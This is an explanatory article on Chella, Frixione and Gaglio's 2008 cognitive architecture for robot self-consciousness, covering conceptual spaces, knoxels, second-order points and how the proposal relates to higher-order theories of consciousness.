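# Chella, Frixione and Gaglio's cognitive architecture for robot self-consciousness

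## The 2008 paper, its authors and the theories behind it

Robot self-consciousness is a research topic on the border of robotics, artificial intelligence and the philosophy of mind. Researchers ask what a robot would need in order to represent itself, including its own perceptions and knowledge, as well as its surroundings. In *A cognitive architecture for robot self-consciousness*, Chella, Frixione and Gaglio (2008) proposed that self-consciousness is based on higher-order perception, which is the robot's perception of its own inner world. They distinguished this from first-order perception, the robot's immediate perception of the outer world, such as when it views a room through its camera and recognises a table. The inner world includes the robot's earlier perceptions, so in higher-order perception the robot can perceive its own seeing of the table.

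A cognitive architecture is a general plan of the parts of a mind, natural or artificial, what each part stores, and how information passes between them. The Palermo architecture has one part for sensor data, one for logical statements and, between them, a geometric space in which points stand for the things perceived. Chella, Frixione and Gaglio added "second-order points", each of which stands for an agent that can reflect on itself, such as the robot, a person or another robot.

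Chella, Frixione and Gaglio presented this addition, the notion of second-order points, under "results" in an abstract with the headings common in medical journals (objective, methods, results and conclusions). A clinical paper would have measurements there. They concluded that the model is effective but raises open problems about the computing power it would need, and that future work should let the robot summarise its own past experiences. The abstract presents a design and an argument for it, so evidence about how robots built this way behave has to come mostly from the group's other papers.

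### The authors and the journal

Antonio Chella and Salvatore Gaglio are engineers. Their paper on a related subject, *In Search of Computational Correlates of Artificial Qualia*, lists them both at the University of Palermo's department of computer engineering. By 2008 the architecture had been under development for almost ten years at the university's RoboticsLab. Marcello Frixione is a philosopher who has taught at Salerno and Genoa. He has written on logic, language and how a formal system should represent concepts that have typical members but no strict definition. That last interest is closely related to the middle part of the architecture, where concepts have a shape and not just a list of conditions.

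By 2008, Chella, Frixione and Gaglio had worked together for a decade or more. In 1997 they published a cognitive architecture for artificial vision, which they later extended to self-consciousness. In 2005 they presented a paper on planning by imagination in CiceRobot, their museum-guide robot, at a machine consciousness symposium of the AISB, the British society for artificial intelligence.

*A Cognitive Approach to Robot Self-Consciousness* (2007), which Chella and Gaglio wrote without Frixione, is the direct forerunner of the 2008 article. They presented it in Arlington, Virginia, in November 2007, at a symposium on AI and consciousness run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The two abstracts open in almost the same words. The main difference is that the authors "claim" in 2007, and "propose" in 2008, that self-consciousness rests on higher-order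 perception. The journal article is eight pages long, two more than the earlier paper, and its abstract centres on second-order points, which the 2007 abstract does not mention.

Chella was also one of the symposium's two editors, according to dblp's *AAAI Fall Symposium 2007* (2007). The other was Riccardo Manzotti, who works on both robotics and the philosophy of mind. Manzotti also wrote the opening article of the October 2008 issue of *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, with Giorgio Buttazzo, a computer engineer in Pisa. The journal normally covers medical topics, and its other issues that autumn carried work on gene expression and mechanical ventilation, but the October issue was a special issue on artificial consciousness. Everything listed for it in dblp's *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine, Volume 44* (2008) is on that theme, except a piece about Vincenzo Tagliasco, a bioengineer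 at Genoa who had written on artificial consciousness with Manzotti. Bioengineering is the most likely reason a medical journal took up the subject. At least one other paper appeared at both the symposium and in the journal. In it, Stevan Harnad and Peter Scherzer argue that researchers should first build a robot that behaves like a person and leave the question of feeling until afterwards (AAAI, 2007).

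### Self-consciousness and phenomenal consciousness

In the 2008 paper, self-consciousness is a robot's perception of its own inner world. This definition leaves out phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, which Harnad and Scherzer call "feeling". A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, such as having toothache.

Self-consciousness in the paper's sense is distinct from subjective experience. Suppose a museum robot passes a red vase, stores the fact that it has seen the vase, and turns back ten minutes later. When a visitor asks why, the robot answers that it saw a vase it had not yet described to the group. The robot is self-conscious in the paper's sense because it has made one of its own perceptions the object of a later one. But we can't tell from the stored record whether the robot had any subjective experience of the vase. Experience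 also seems possible without self-consciousness. A newborn with colic presumably feels pain well before it can think of itself as being in pain.

Writers in the field use these terms differently, even within the same special issue, which can mislead readers. Buttazzo (2008), in *Artificial consciousness*, wrote that intelligence shows in behaviour that tests can measure, whereas self-consciousness is "a property of an internal brain state, which cannot be measured". This applies to phenomenal consciousness, if to anything, but not to what Chella, Frixione and Gaglio meant, since an engineer can search the robot's memory for representations of its earlier perceptions. Buttazzo also thought that a network as complex as the human brain was necessary for a machine to become self-aware. He estimated that simulating one would take about five million gigabytes of memory, and extrapolated from the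 growth of personal computers that they would have this much in 2029. The Palermo definition depends on whether the right things are among the objects the system perceives, not on the system's size.

Chrisley (2008), in *Philosophical foundations of artificial consciousness*, also in the special issue, set out to examine whether artificial consciousness is even more hopeless than artificial intelligence. Many people conclude that it is because they think phenomenal consciousness, the "what-it-is-like" character of consciousness, is beyond the reach of computation. At the 2007 symposium, Menant (2007), in *Proposal for an Approach to Artificial Consciousness Based on Self-Consciousness*, urged researchers to shift their attention from phenomenal consciousness to self-consciousness. Perconti and Plebe (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and consciousness*, still recommend that near-term work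 concentrate on carefully defined, weak forms of self-consciousness, which they distinguish from phenomenal consciousness and from access consciousness, usually understood as the availability of information for reasoning and action.

Chella holds that engineers should not ignore phenomenal consciousness. The roboticist Owen Holland had distinguished weak artificial consciousness, in which a machine behaves in some respects as if it were conscious, from strong artificial consciousness, in which it has real conscious feelings. In *Artificial Consciousness*, Chella and Manzotti (2011) found the distinction useful for a time but doubted that it would hold up. They argued that humans acquired phenomenal consciousness through a long and demanding evolutionary process, and that it would be bizarre if all its advantages had been available without it. They concluded that engineers should not expect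 to do better by skipping the problem. This argument assumes that evolution selected experience for what it does, which can be denied. If experience is only a by-product of certain kinds of brain processing, a robot with different processing might get the advantages and feel nothing. Chella and Manzotti themselves allowed that it was "still a shot in the dark" whether phenomenal consciousness is a requirement of some special architecture or an effect of it. In *Consciousness in Humanoid Robots*, Chella, Cangelosi and colleagues (2019) again noted that the word "consciousness" has no accepted definition, and separated consciousness as experience from consciousness as function. Taken by itself, the 2008 paper's definition describes consciousness as function.

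### Inner perception and higher-order thought

According to higher-order theories of consciousness, a mental state is conscious because the subject represents itself as being in that state. If such a theory is correct, the gap between function and experience is smaller than the vase example suggests, and giving a system awareness of its own perceptions would do much to make those perceptions conscious.

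The usual starting point is that mental states can occur unconsciously. The best-known illustration, from the Australian philosopher David Armstrong, is a long-distance truck driver who "comes to" and realises that he has been driving for some time without any awareness of doing so. He must have been seeing the road, because he steered round the bends and did not crash, but on Armstrong's account he was not aware of seeing it. In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), Armstrong compared this awareness to perception and attributed it to a mechanism in the brain that scans the brain's other states. John Locke had expressed a similar idea in 1690, when he defined consciousness as "the perception of what passes in a man's own mind".

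William Lycan, an American philosopher, developed this inner-perception theory in *Consciousness* (1987) and *Consciousness and Experience* (1996). He holds that consciousness is the working of internal attention mechanisms directed at the mind's lower-level states. Attention comes in degrees and can shift between objects, which helps explain why a person may be dimly aware of a headache and sharply aware of it a moment later.

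David Rosenthal, in a series of papers from the 1980s on, agreed that a state is not conscious if the subject is in no way aware of it, but he disagreed about the kind of awareness required. On his higher-order thought theory, my seeing of red is conscious when I have a thought, at the same time and without consciously inferring it from anything, that I am seeing red. Rosenthal held that this higher-order thought is normally unconscious, which avoids a regress. If it had to be conscious, it would need a further conscious thought about it, and so on forever. The second-order thought becomes conscious only when a person introspects, deliberately attending to what is going on in the mind, and so has a third-order thought about it.

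In practice, the two theories differ in what abilities a creature needs to be conscious. Rosenthal's theory requires a thought such as "I am seeing red", and to have that thought the creature needs concepts, including some concept of seeing and some way of thinking of itself. The inner perception that Armstrong and Lycan describe may need much less, just as a person can see a shade they have no word for. A robot designer following Rosenthal would therefore begin with sentence-like representations about the robot's states, while one following Armstrong or Lycan would begin with a monitor that takes those states as input.

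The Palermo proposal's vocabulary resembles that of inner-perception theories, since Chella, Frixione and Gaglio wrote of "higher order perception" and of an inner world that the robot perceives. This resemblance does not show that the proposal derived from those theories. The paper's abstract names no philosopher and concerns the robot's self-consciousness, whereas Armstrong, Lycan and Rosenthal set out to explain what makes an ordinary mental state, such as a pain or a glimpse of the road, conscious. The robot could meet the 2008 definition even if every higher-order theory were false. It would then have representations of its own perceptions, but whether it had experiences would remain an open question. If the inner-perception theory were true, the same robot would have a much stronger claim to conscious experience, provided its higher-order representations were of the kind the theory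 requires.

### McCarthy and Sloman

The influences Chella and Gaglio named come from artificial intelligence. In their slides for the 2007 symposium, they cited John McCarthy's list of questions that a robot should be able to answer about itself and also cited Aaron Sloman.

In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, McCarthy (1995), a founder of artificial intelligence who also gave the field its name, held that "consciousness of self" in AI consists in a program's having certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes and state of mind. He argued that a robot needs such facts to operate in the everyday world and do the jobs people give it. For instance, it should keep a journal of physical and mental events so that it can refer back to what it used to believe, and it should be able to observe its own goals and how it came by its present beliefs. It also has to recognise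 its own ignorance. A person asked whether the president is sitting or standing at this moment knows at once that thinking won't produce the answer. A robot without knowledge of its own knowledge might keep searching its memory when it should go and find out.

McCarthy expected many features of human consciousness to be useful in a robot and some not to be, so he did not want to copy people faithfully. He also noted that some abilities people lack had already proved feasible in limited settings. In the version he revised until 2002, McCarthy (1995) distinguished conscious from unconscious information in a way close to the Palermo idea. Conscious information is information that the system can observe, and observing it yields further conscious knowledge about it. The robot can thus observe its own states, and the definition does not refer to what observing feels like.

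Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at Birmingham, approached the matter through the design of whole minds. His architectures have one layer that reacts to the surroundings, one that deliberates about possible actions, and one he called meta-management, which monitors and steers the other two. At the 2007 symposium, he gave an invited talk on why some machines may need qualia, the felt qualities of experience, and how they could have them. He suggested, as he had earlier with Chrisley, that a machine able to attend to the intermediate states of its own perceptual system, such as how an object looks from a given position as opposed to what shape it has, would have reason to develop concepts for those states. Such a machine could end up as puzzled about its qualia as human philosophers are about theirs. A critic can reply that puzzlement is just more behaviour, which a machine might produce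 without feeling anything. Sloman thought such objections rest on a confused notion of what else there is to explain.

McCarthy and Sloman gave the Palermo group different parts of a specification. McCarthy offered fragments of a logical language in which a robot could state facts about its own mind, but a sentence such as "I saw the vase" is of little use to a robot unless something connects it to the camera. Sloman described where self-monitoring belongs in an architecture, but not the format in which a perception should be stored so that the robot can perceive it again. Chella, Frixione and Gaglio already had a geometric format from their work on vision.

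## How the robot represents what it sees

The geometric format came out of a problem in computer vision. A camera delivers a grid of pixels, while a reasoning program works with statements such as "the table blocks the path". In *Understanding dynamic scenes* (2000), Chella, Frixione and Gaglio observed that vision researchers had concentrated on recovering shapes and motion from images, while AI researchers had created languages for describing events and actions, and that the two traditions had developed separately. They connected the two with a layer of geometric representation that they had introduced in *A cognitive architecture for artificial vision* (1997). This layer gives the robot's symbols their meaning, so that the word "table" in its logic stands for a certain arrangement of points in a space.

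### One scene in three areas

Suppose a robot has to leave a room and a table stands between it and the door. In the architecture's subconceptual area, vision algorithms pick out contours, edges and textures in the camera image and use them to build a 3D model of the scene. The conceptual area stores this model as points in a geometric space, with one point for the tabletop and one for each leg. The linguistic area stores statements in a logical language, for instance that there is a table and that it blocks the robot's path.

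The three areas work at the same time, and information flows up and down between them. Some computations run only upwards, from the sensors to the statements. In others, the robot uses what it already knows to interpret the image. If it has identified a tabletop and three legs, it has reason to look for a fourth leg behind a chair, because it knows that tables usually have four.

Chella, Frixione and Gaglio located the robot's awareness in the conceptual area. In their paper in AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Next Generation Approaches to Machine Consciousness* (2005), they followed the linguist Ray Jackendoff, whose "intermediate level" theory places consciousness between low-level sensory processing and thought. Describing the area as the site of awareness doesn't change how it works, and an engineer who thought the robot had no awareness could build and use it in the same way.

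Building the 3D model takes a lot of computation. Researchers disagree about whether human vision uses full 3D models. Chella, Frixione and Gaglio sided with the vision scientist David Marr, who thought that it does, against theories that rely on combinations of flat views. As a result, their robot has to reconstruct a changing scene in 3D in real time. In 2005 they thought this feasible only for simple scenes with a few slow-moving objects, and Chella and Gaglio repeated that judgement in 2009. CiceRobot had some help because its conceptual space already contained a map of its surroundings, but a map doesn't help with tracking moving people.

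### Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces

The theory behind the middle area comes from Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist at Lund University. In *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, Gärdenfors (2004) argued that symbols are too coarse for many purposes and networks of artificial neurons too fine-grained, and proposed a geometric level between them. A conceptual space has a number of quality dimensions, which are ways in which things can be alike or different, such as temperature, weight, pitch or height. Each thing is a point whose coordinates are its values on those dimensions, and the distance between two points measures how dissimilar the two things are. For example, orange is closer to yellow than to blue. Gärdenfors held that people and other animals can represent qualities this way without an inner language.

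Concepts are regions of the space. Gärdenfors proposed that a natural concept is a convex region, one that contains every point between any two of its points. For example, any shade between two shades of red is also red. He pointed to the same pattern in a 1961 study of American vowels by Fairbanks and Grubb. When their results are plotted by two of the frequencies in each vowel's sound, the examples of each vowel form a convex patch. An artificial concept such as the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to green things up to some date and to blue things afterwards, does not correspond to a convex region in the ordinary space. Gärdenfors thought convexity was necessary for a natural concept but perhaps not sufficient.

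Convexity also fits the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's finding that people judge some members of a category to be more typical than others. For example, they judge robins to be more typical birds than penguins. The more central points in a convex region can represent the typical members. Conversely, if a system stores one typical example of each category and assigns every new point to the category of the nearest example, measured by ordinary straight-line distance, it always divides the space into convex regions.

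The theory provides no general method for finding the right dimensions. Gärdenfors thought the main obstacle to applying it was not knowing what they are, and wrote that we have only a very sketchy understanding of how people perceive shape. The Palermo group needed shape most, so they had to choose dimensions for it themselves.

### Knoxels and the distance between them

The group called a point in a conceptual space a knoxel, by analogy with "pixel". Chella, Frixione and Gaglio, in *Conceptual Spaces for Computer Vision Representations*, made each knoxel a superquadric, one of a family of 3D shapes that computer graphics also uses. The surface of a superquadric centred on the origin consists of the points

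x = a₁ · cos^ε₁(η) · cos^ε₂(ω)
y = a₂ · cos^ε₁(η) · sin^ε₂(ω)
z = a₃ · sin^ε₁(η)

where η runs from the bottom of the shape to the top, like latitude on a globe, and ω runs around it, like longitude. The numbers a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the lengths of the axes, measured from the centre. The exponents ε₁ and ε₂ are the "form factors". When both are 1 and the axes are equal, the shape is a sphere. Lower form factors make it squarer, until it is nearly a box, and higher ones make it pointed. A low ε₁ with ε₂ at 1 gives a cylinder.

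These five numbers define the shape. Six more specify its displacement, which consists of three coordinates for the position of its centre and three angles for its orientation. A knoxel for a motionless object is therefore a list of 11 numbers. The table below gives the lists for two identical boxes that face the same way and stand 3 units apart.

| Part of the knoxel | Numbers | Box A | Box B |
|---|---|---|---|
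| Shape | Three axis lengths | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Shape | Two form factors | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Displacement | Three coordinates | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Displacement | Three angles | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The distance between two knoxels k and k′ is

d(k, k′) = ws · ‖difference in shape‖ + wd · ‖difference in displacement‖

The double bars stand for Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. The weights ws and wd determine how much shape and displacement count. With ws = 1 and wd = 0, only shape counts, so the distance between the two boxes is 0, which is what a robot needs when deciding what kind of thing each one is. With wd = 1, the distance is 3 whatever the value of ws, because the boxes have the same shape.

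The formula also has awkward consequences. It adds angles to lengths, so if the robot works in metres and radians, rotating a box by a quarter turn (about 1.57 radians) counts as much as moving it 1.57 metres. The same box can also have two descriptions. A box with horizontal axes of 1 and 2, turned by 90 degrees, fills the same space as an unturned box with axes of 2 and 1, yet the formula gives the two a difference in shape of about 1.4. Designers who noticed this could prevent it with a convention, such as always listing the longer horizontal axis first. Chella and colleagues listed the choice of dimensions and distance measures among the open problems.

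The space worked well for simple shapes. The group found that a single-layer perceptron, a simple neural network that can draw only flat boundaries, could separate the knoxels of boxes, cylinders and spheres. The region on one side of a flat boundary is convex, as is the overlap of several such regions, so these concepts fit Gärdenfors's criterion.

Superquadrics suit columns and furniture better than potted plants or coats. Chella, Frixione and Gaglio considered them an acceptable compromise between compressing the scene and limiting computation. The 11 numbers also leave out colour, so a red vase and a white one of the same shape, standing in the same place, would have identical knoxels. Gärdenfors's theory allows colour dimensions, but a designer who wants the robot to tell the vases apart has to add them. In a later framework by Pirrone and Chella, concepts emerge as clusters of similar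 points, and the system learns its symbols from these clusters. That system learns more than the earlier one, but it still starts with separate spaces for qualities such as colour, texture, shape and position.

### Hammers and the focus of attention

Machine vision already had "feature spaces", in which a list of numbers represents each object and similar objects lie close together. Engineers usually chose the features to tell objects apart, took them from low-level properties of the image, and treated each object as a whole. Chella and colleagues wanted a description of the scene that a logical language could use, so the robot has to represent the parts of an object.

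Their standard example is a hammer. No single superquadric has the shape of a hammer, so they represented it as a pair of knoxels, one for the handle and one for the head. The concept of a hammer is then a set of such pairs, one for each possible hammer. The robot can't recognise hammers just by checking for one knoxel in the region for handles and another in the region for heads, because a broom handle in one corner of a workshop and a loose hammer head in another would pass that test. The coordinates of the two knoxels also have to fit together, as they do in the set of pairs. In the Palermo system, these coordinates implicitly encode relations such as "the head is attached to the end of the handle", which rival systems often stored explicitly in a graph.

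To find a hammer in a scene, the system uses a focus of attention, which Chella, Frixione and Gaglio compared to a spot of light scanning the conceptual space. If the system comes across a long, thin knoxel that could be a handle, it hypothesises that a hammer is present, because the linguistic area contains the information that a hammer has a handle and a head. It then moves the focus to where the head should be. If it finds a suitable knoxel there, it asserts that the scene contains a hammer. The system makes this assertion only after finding all the expected parts, so it would not recognise a hammer with its head under a cloth.

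Chella and colleagues called this the linguistic mode of attention, because stored statements guide the search. A second mode, the associative mode, depends on learning. If the system has often seen hammers next to boxes, it learns to expect a box whenever it sees a hammer, although no statement connects them. The 1997 architecture implemented both modes with a Hopfield network, an associative memory that can complete a stored pattern from a fragment. Delays in the network's connections let one pattern activate the next, so the pattern for the handle can activate the one for the head.

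### Moving shapes

A robot in a museum also has to deal with things that move. Chella, Frixione and Gaglio assumed that people perceive a simple motion as a whole rather than as a series of still frames, and they wanted a single point in the robot's space to represent both a shape and its motion.

They did this with a Fourier decomposition, which expresses a quantity that changes over time as a constant plus a sum of waves of increasing frequency. Imagine a visitor who paces back and forth, half a metre either side of a spot 2 metres from the wall. The visitor's distance from the wall at time t is roughly

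p(t) = 2 + 0.5 · cos(2πt / T)

where T is the time taken to pace there and back. The constant is 2, the first wave has a size of 0.5, and all the others have a size of zero. The robot can store these few numbers in place of a long series of positions. It does the same for each of the 11 parameters, so each axis of the original space splits into a group of axes. With a constant and three waves, each parameter needs seven numbers, because every wave has a size and a phase, and the list grows from 11 numbers to 77. A stationary object has zeros for all the waves and keeps only its constants, so the space for still scenes is a special case of the one for moving scenes.

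Waves describe pacing better than they describe a ball that rolls away and does not come back, because approximating a straight run takes many waves. Chella's *Conceptual Spaces and Robotic Emotions* describes the ball more simply by adding its speed and acceleration as further dimensions.

### Situations, actions and imagination

In the Palermo group's terms, a situation is a configuration of knoxels at one time. When the robot is heading for the table, the situation consists of the stationary table's knoxels and the moving robot's own knoxel. An action is a change from one situation to another. When the robot turns to avoid the table, its motion changes, so its knoxel jumps to a different place in the space while the table's knoxels stay where they are. The group called this jump a "scattering" and treated it as instantaneous. This is a simplification, since real robots turn gradually,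 but it gives the robot definite points at which one situation ends and the next begins. The robot can perform an action itself or watch one, as when a visitor steps aside. In 2000 Chella and colleagues illustrated the scheme with a vision system that observed people moving and interacting.

The robot represents its own body in its conceptual space as one object among others. This records where the robot is and how it is moving, but not what it perceives. Chella, Frixione and Gaglio later introduced second-order points to record its perceptions.

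A configuration of knoxels can also represent a scene that the robot is only imagining, such as a goal or a danger. The robot needs to tell imagined scenes from perceived ones, or it might brake for a table that isn't there. Chella, Frixione and Gaglio gave each knoxel a mark that reads either "perceived" or "imagined". They also wanted the space to hold remembered scenes, which a mark with only two values can't distinguish from both of the other kinds. The robot would need something more, such as a record of when it saw the table, to tell a remembered table from an imagined one.

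Such marks are called "valuations", and some concern emotion. In Chella's paper on emotions, each knoxel has a circle around it whose radius represents the knoxel's prominence at that moment. If people block the way to an exhibit and the robot fails to imagine a way past them, the system generates a response that Chella called frustration, and the circle around the exhibit's knoxel shrinks.

### From points to statements

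The linguistic area has one component for general definitions and another for facts about the present scene. The definition of the action Avoid has a situation called Blocked_path, involving the robot and an obstacle, as its precondition and a situation called Free_path as its effect. When the robot goes round the table, it can record this particular action in five statements.

| Statement | Meaning |
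|---|---|
| Blocked_path(b) | b is a situation in which something blocks the robot's path |
| Free_path(f) | f is a situation in which the path is free |
| Avoid(a) | a is an action of avoiding |
| precond(a, b) | a requires that b hold beforehand |
| effect(a, f) | a results in f |

In Chella and Gaglio's example from the museum, CiceRobot matched an expected image with the image from its camera, then produced statements that its path was free, that armchairs were in front of it and to its right, and that a column was to its left.

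Knoxels fix the meaning of each term in these statements. "Column" refers to points with a certain shape, and b refers to a particular configuration of the robot and the table. This connects the statements to the camera, a connection that a sentence in McCarthy's logical language lacks by itself. In *Symbolic and conceptual representation of dynamic scenes*, Gaglio, Chella and Frixione later used the same approach to interpret McCarthy's situation calculus, a logic of action, on conceptual spaces. The statements leave out some of the geometry because the designers put into the definitions only what the robot needs for its inferences. Blocked_path(b), for example, omits the table's width and its distance from the wall.

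The robot can go back to the conceptual space for such details, and this changes how it plans. A classical planning program such as STRIPS, from 1971, uses logical inference to check whether an action is possible, and represents the result by adding and deleting statements. The Palermo robot can check the geometry directly and represent the result as a new configuration of knoxels. In the 2005 paper in AISB's proceedings, the robot first made a rough symbolic plan for getting from one room to another, then simulated the journey in its conceptual space, where the edge of a table lay in its path to the door. Recognising a Blocked_path situation led the robot to expect that avoiding the table would produce a Free_path situation, and it looked for a way round.

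When several actions are possible, the robot can choose the one whose expected result lies closest to its goal in the conceptual space. This rule is sensible in an open room but works poorly in front of a long barrier, where the robot may have to move away from the door to reach it. Chella, Frixione and Gaglio offered the rule only as an example of a criterion. Their robot also judges each simulated step and imagines alternatives to unsatisfactory ones, so it can discover a dead end before it moves.

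## How the robot represents its own perceiving

Chella, Frixione and Gaglio turned an earlier state of the robot's whole conceptual space into a single new point, so that the robot could represent its own seeing as well as its position.

### From an armchair to "I saw an armchair"

In their 2007 slides, Chella and Gaglio outlined how the robot represents its own perceiving. A second-order knoxel at time t describes the robot's perception of its conceptual space at t − δ, where δ is a delay of unspecified length. The earlier space already contained a knoxel for the robot's own body, so the robot now represents itself perceiving a scene that includes it.

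Take a delay of one second and a museum robot that passes an armchair. Over three seconds it would build up these representations.

| Time | Order | What the robot represents | Rough equivalent in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | First | The armchair and its own moving body | "There is an armchair on my right" |
| 10:00:01 | Second | Its conceptual space at 10:00:00 | "I saw an armchair on my right" |
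| 10:00:02 | Third | Its second-order point of 10:00:01 | "I was aware of having seen an armchair" |

At 10:00:01 the robot also has a new first-order perception, in which the armchair is a little further behind. The second-order point exists alongside this perception.

The procedure can repeat indefinitely, so the robot keeps embedding models of its earlier conceptual spaces in later ones for as long as it operates. Chella and Gaglio took the points of all orders together as the basis of the robot's introspection. Rosenthal reserves the word "introspection" for third-order thoughts, so a robot can introspect in Chella and Gaglio's sense one order lower than in Rosenthal's.

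In the linguistic area, higher-order knoxels correspond to "meta-predicates", which describe the robot perceiving itself and its own actions. Chella and Gaglio gave no examples, but in the group's usual notation the armchair episode might yield Perceiving(p), perceiver(p, robot) and content(p, s). Here p is an act of perceiving, the robot is the perceiver, and s is the situation it perceived, with an armchair on the right. This keeps the content of the perception separate from the facts, so if the robot later learns that the armchair was a crate under a dust sheet, it can withdraw the statement that there was an armchair and still truthfully report that it seemed to see one.

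If a visitor asks the robot what it saw, its focus of attention scans the objects within one earlier state of the conceptual space. Chella and Gaglio called this synchronic attention. If the visitor asks what it did, the focus scans a series of states in order, which they called diachronic attention, and finds the moment when the robot's own knoxel jumped because the robot turned to avoid the armchair. They expected the robot to answer questions about past situations, goals and plans by inspecting the geometry in this way. More abstract questions, such as McCarthy's "What does my belief in p depend on?", would mostly need reasoning in the linguistic area.

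The Palermo robot differs in two ways from a dashboard camera, which also stores earlier scenes with the time attached but isn't considered self-conscious. The robot applies the same attention mechanism that picks out armchairs to its earlier scenes, and it assigns each scene to a perceiver. Without a perceiver in the record, it could tell the visitor that there had been an armchair but not that it had seen one.

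### A point for each agent

In the 2008 abstract, Chella and colleagues use each second-order point to represent a self-reflective agent, either the robot itself or another agent. In the 2007 slides, each point represents only a past state of the robot's own conceptual space.

The accounts are consistent if a second-order point represents an agent by describing that agent's conceptual space. The robot's own point then describes what the robot perceived a second ago, and a visitor's point describes what the robot takes the visitor to perceive. A diagram in the slides gives this reading some support. It labels an ordinary knoxel kₐ and a second-order one Kₐ, with the time t − δ beside it, which suggests that Kₐ represents the same thing as a perceiver. But the 2008 abstract does not mention time, so it leaves open whether an agent whose perceptions change every second needs a new point each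 second or one point that moves.

A robot guide would benefit from having points for other agents. If a column hides the armchair from a visitor, the robot's own point includes the armchair and the visitor's point does not, so the robot has a reason to mention it. If someone moves the armchair while the visitor is out of the room, the armchair should stay in its old place in the visitor's point. Psychologists test whether young children can keep track of another person's outdated beliefs by telling them stories in which someone moves a toy without a character seeing it.

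The robot can copy its own conceptual space, but it has to guess the visitor's from where the visitor is standing and looking. It also has to know which point is its own. A robot that fails to recognise itself in a mirror might add a point for "another robot" and represent that robot as seeing the armchair. It could avoid this mistake by identifying its own point as the only one whose content it can copy directly. The restriction to self-reflective agents is harder to justify, because a dog can see the armchair too, and a robot predicting where the dog will run needs some way to represent that.

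The 2007 slides also define no distance between two whole conceptual spaces. The distance formula for ordinary knoxels compares lists of the same length, but a conceptual space may hold five knoxels in one room and forty in the next. An existing measure such as the Hausdorff distance would work. It is the largest distance from any point in either collection to the nearest point in the other. If one agent perceives objects at 0 and 5 metres along a corridor and another perceives them at 0 and 6 metres, the distance between the two collections is 1. If the second agent also perceives something at 9 metres, the distance rises to 4. With such a measure, the robot could work out which of two visitors has the view more like its own.

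### The cost of remembering everything

Chella and Gaglio's last slide listed two open problems. One was real-time 3D modelling, and the other was how to store, at each moment, the information from all the earlier higher-order spaces, back to the beginning of the robot's life.

How serious the storage problem is depends on how the robot stores its records, as some invented figures show. Suppose it adds 10 knoxels a second for an hour. If later records simply point back to earlier ones, it needs 10 × 3,600 = 36,000 entries. If each second's record contains its own copy of everything so far, the first holds 10 entries, the second 20 and the last 36,000, and the total is

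10 × (1 + 2 + … + 3,600) = 10 × 3,600 × 3,601 / 2 ≈ 64.8 million

At 77 four-byte numbers per moving knoxel, the shared records take up about 11 megabytes after an hour and the copied ones about 20 gigabytes. Over an eight-hour day, the shared records grow eightfold, to 89 megabytes, while the copies grow 64-fold, to about 1.3 terabytes.

Sharing therefore solves most of the problem, at least for a robot that perceives so little, but only if the robot never alters an old record. If the robot learns that the object is a crate and corrects the original record, every later record that points to it changes too, and the robot loses its evidence that it once took the crate for an armchair.

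The 2008 abstract recommends summaries of past experience but does not explain how the robot would make them. Language is an obvious candidate within the architecture, since Chella and Gaglio wrote in 2009 that its role is to "summarize" what happens in the conceptual area. The robot could keep the statement that it passed twelve armchairs and turned aside for one, and discard the geometry. It could then no longer check how wide that armchair was or whether a visitor had been standing behind it.

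### Perceiving or remembering

A description of the conceptual space at t − δ could equally be a memory of an earlier perception or a perception of it. Chella himself, writing with Manzotti, later warned that the labels on the boxes in an architecture diagram are claims that need to be justified elsewhere, and "higher-order perception" is such a label.

On Rosenthal's higher-order theory, a thought about a mental state makes that state conscious only if the two occur at the same time. Armstrong's truck driver may recall a bend in the road after "coming to", but this does not make the earlier seeing of the bend conscious. Likewise, a robot that consults its records at noon does not thereby make its ten o'clock perception of the armchair conscious.

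A short delay need not rule out perception. Any monitoring mechanism takes time, including one in a brain, and we see the Sun as it was eight minutes ago. It matters more whether the robot represents its perception as happening now. Rosenthal and Weisberg (2008), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, held that thinking of a thing as present is enough to make one conscious of it, even without sensing or perceiving it. By that standard the robot would not need an inner sense, and a suitable statement in the linguistic area might be enough. But the statement would have to be "I am seeing an armchair", so a record with an earlier time attached would not qualify, because it amounts to "I saw an armchair".

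If δ were zero, the conceptual space at time t would contain a point describing the whole space at time t, including the point itself. That description would have to include a description of itself, and so on forever. The delay prevents this regress because each point describes only an earlier state of the space. A designer could also avoid the regress without a delay by having the second-order point describe only the first-order knoxels of the same moment. The robot would then represent its seeing of the armchair while still seeing it, which comes closer to what Rosenthal requires.

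In 2009 Chella and Gaglio proposed that the robot's "phenomenal experience" is the process in which it generates an image of the scene it expects and matches this image to the one from its camera. They used the term in a "somewhat metaphorical" sense and took no position on whether the robot truly experiences anything. Their proposal does not rely on second-order points, which the Palermo group uses to explain self-consciousness. The matching process concerns the armchair and requires no record of having seen it, so the proposal is closer to a first-order theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* describes such theories as explaining conscious experience mainly through states directed at the world.

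### Records that are wrong or have no target

If the dust sheet fools the robot into perceiving an armchair, a later record that it saw an armchair is correct, because that is how the scene appeared to it. The record is wrong only if it misstates the perception, for instance by listing an armchair when the robot perceived a crate. In an extreme case, a software fault might create a record of seeing an armchair while the camera was off. Such errors are rare when the robot copies its perceptions into the record, but more likely when it summarises them, because a summary that merges twelve armchairs into one typical armchair will misdescribe some of the perceptions it replaces.

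Philosophers including Karen Neander and Ned Block have used similar cases against higher-order theories of human consciousness. Suppose someone's visual system registers red, but the person has a higher-order thought of seeing green. Does the person experience red or green? And if the visual system registers nothing, which state is the conscious one?

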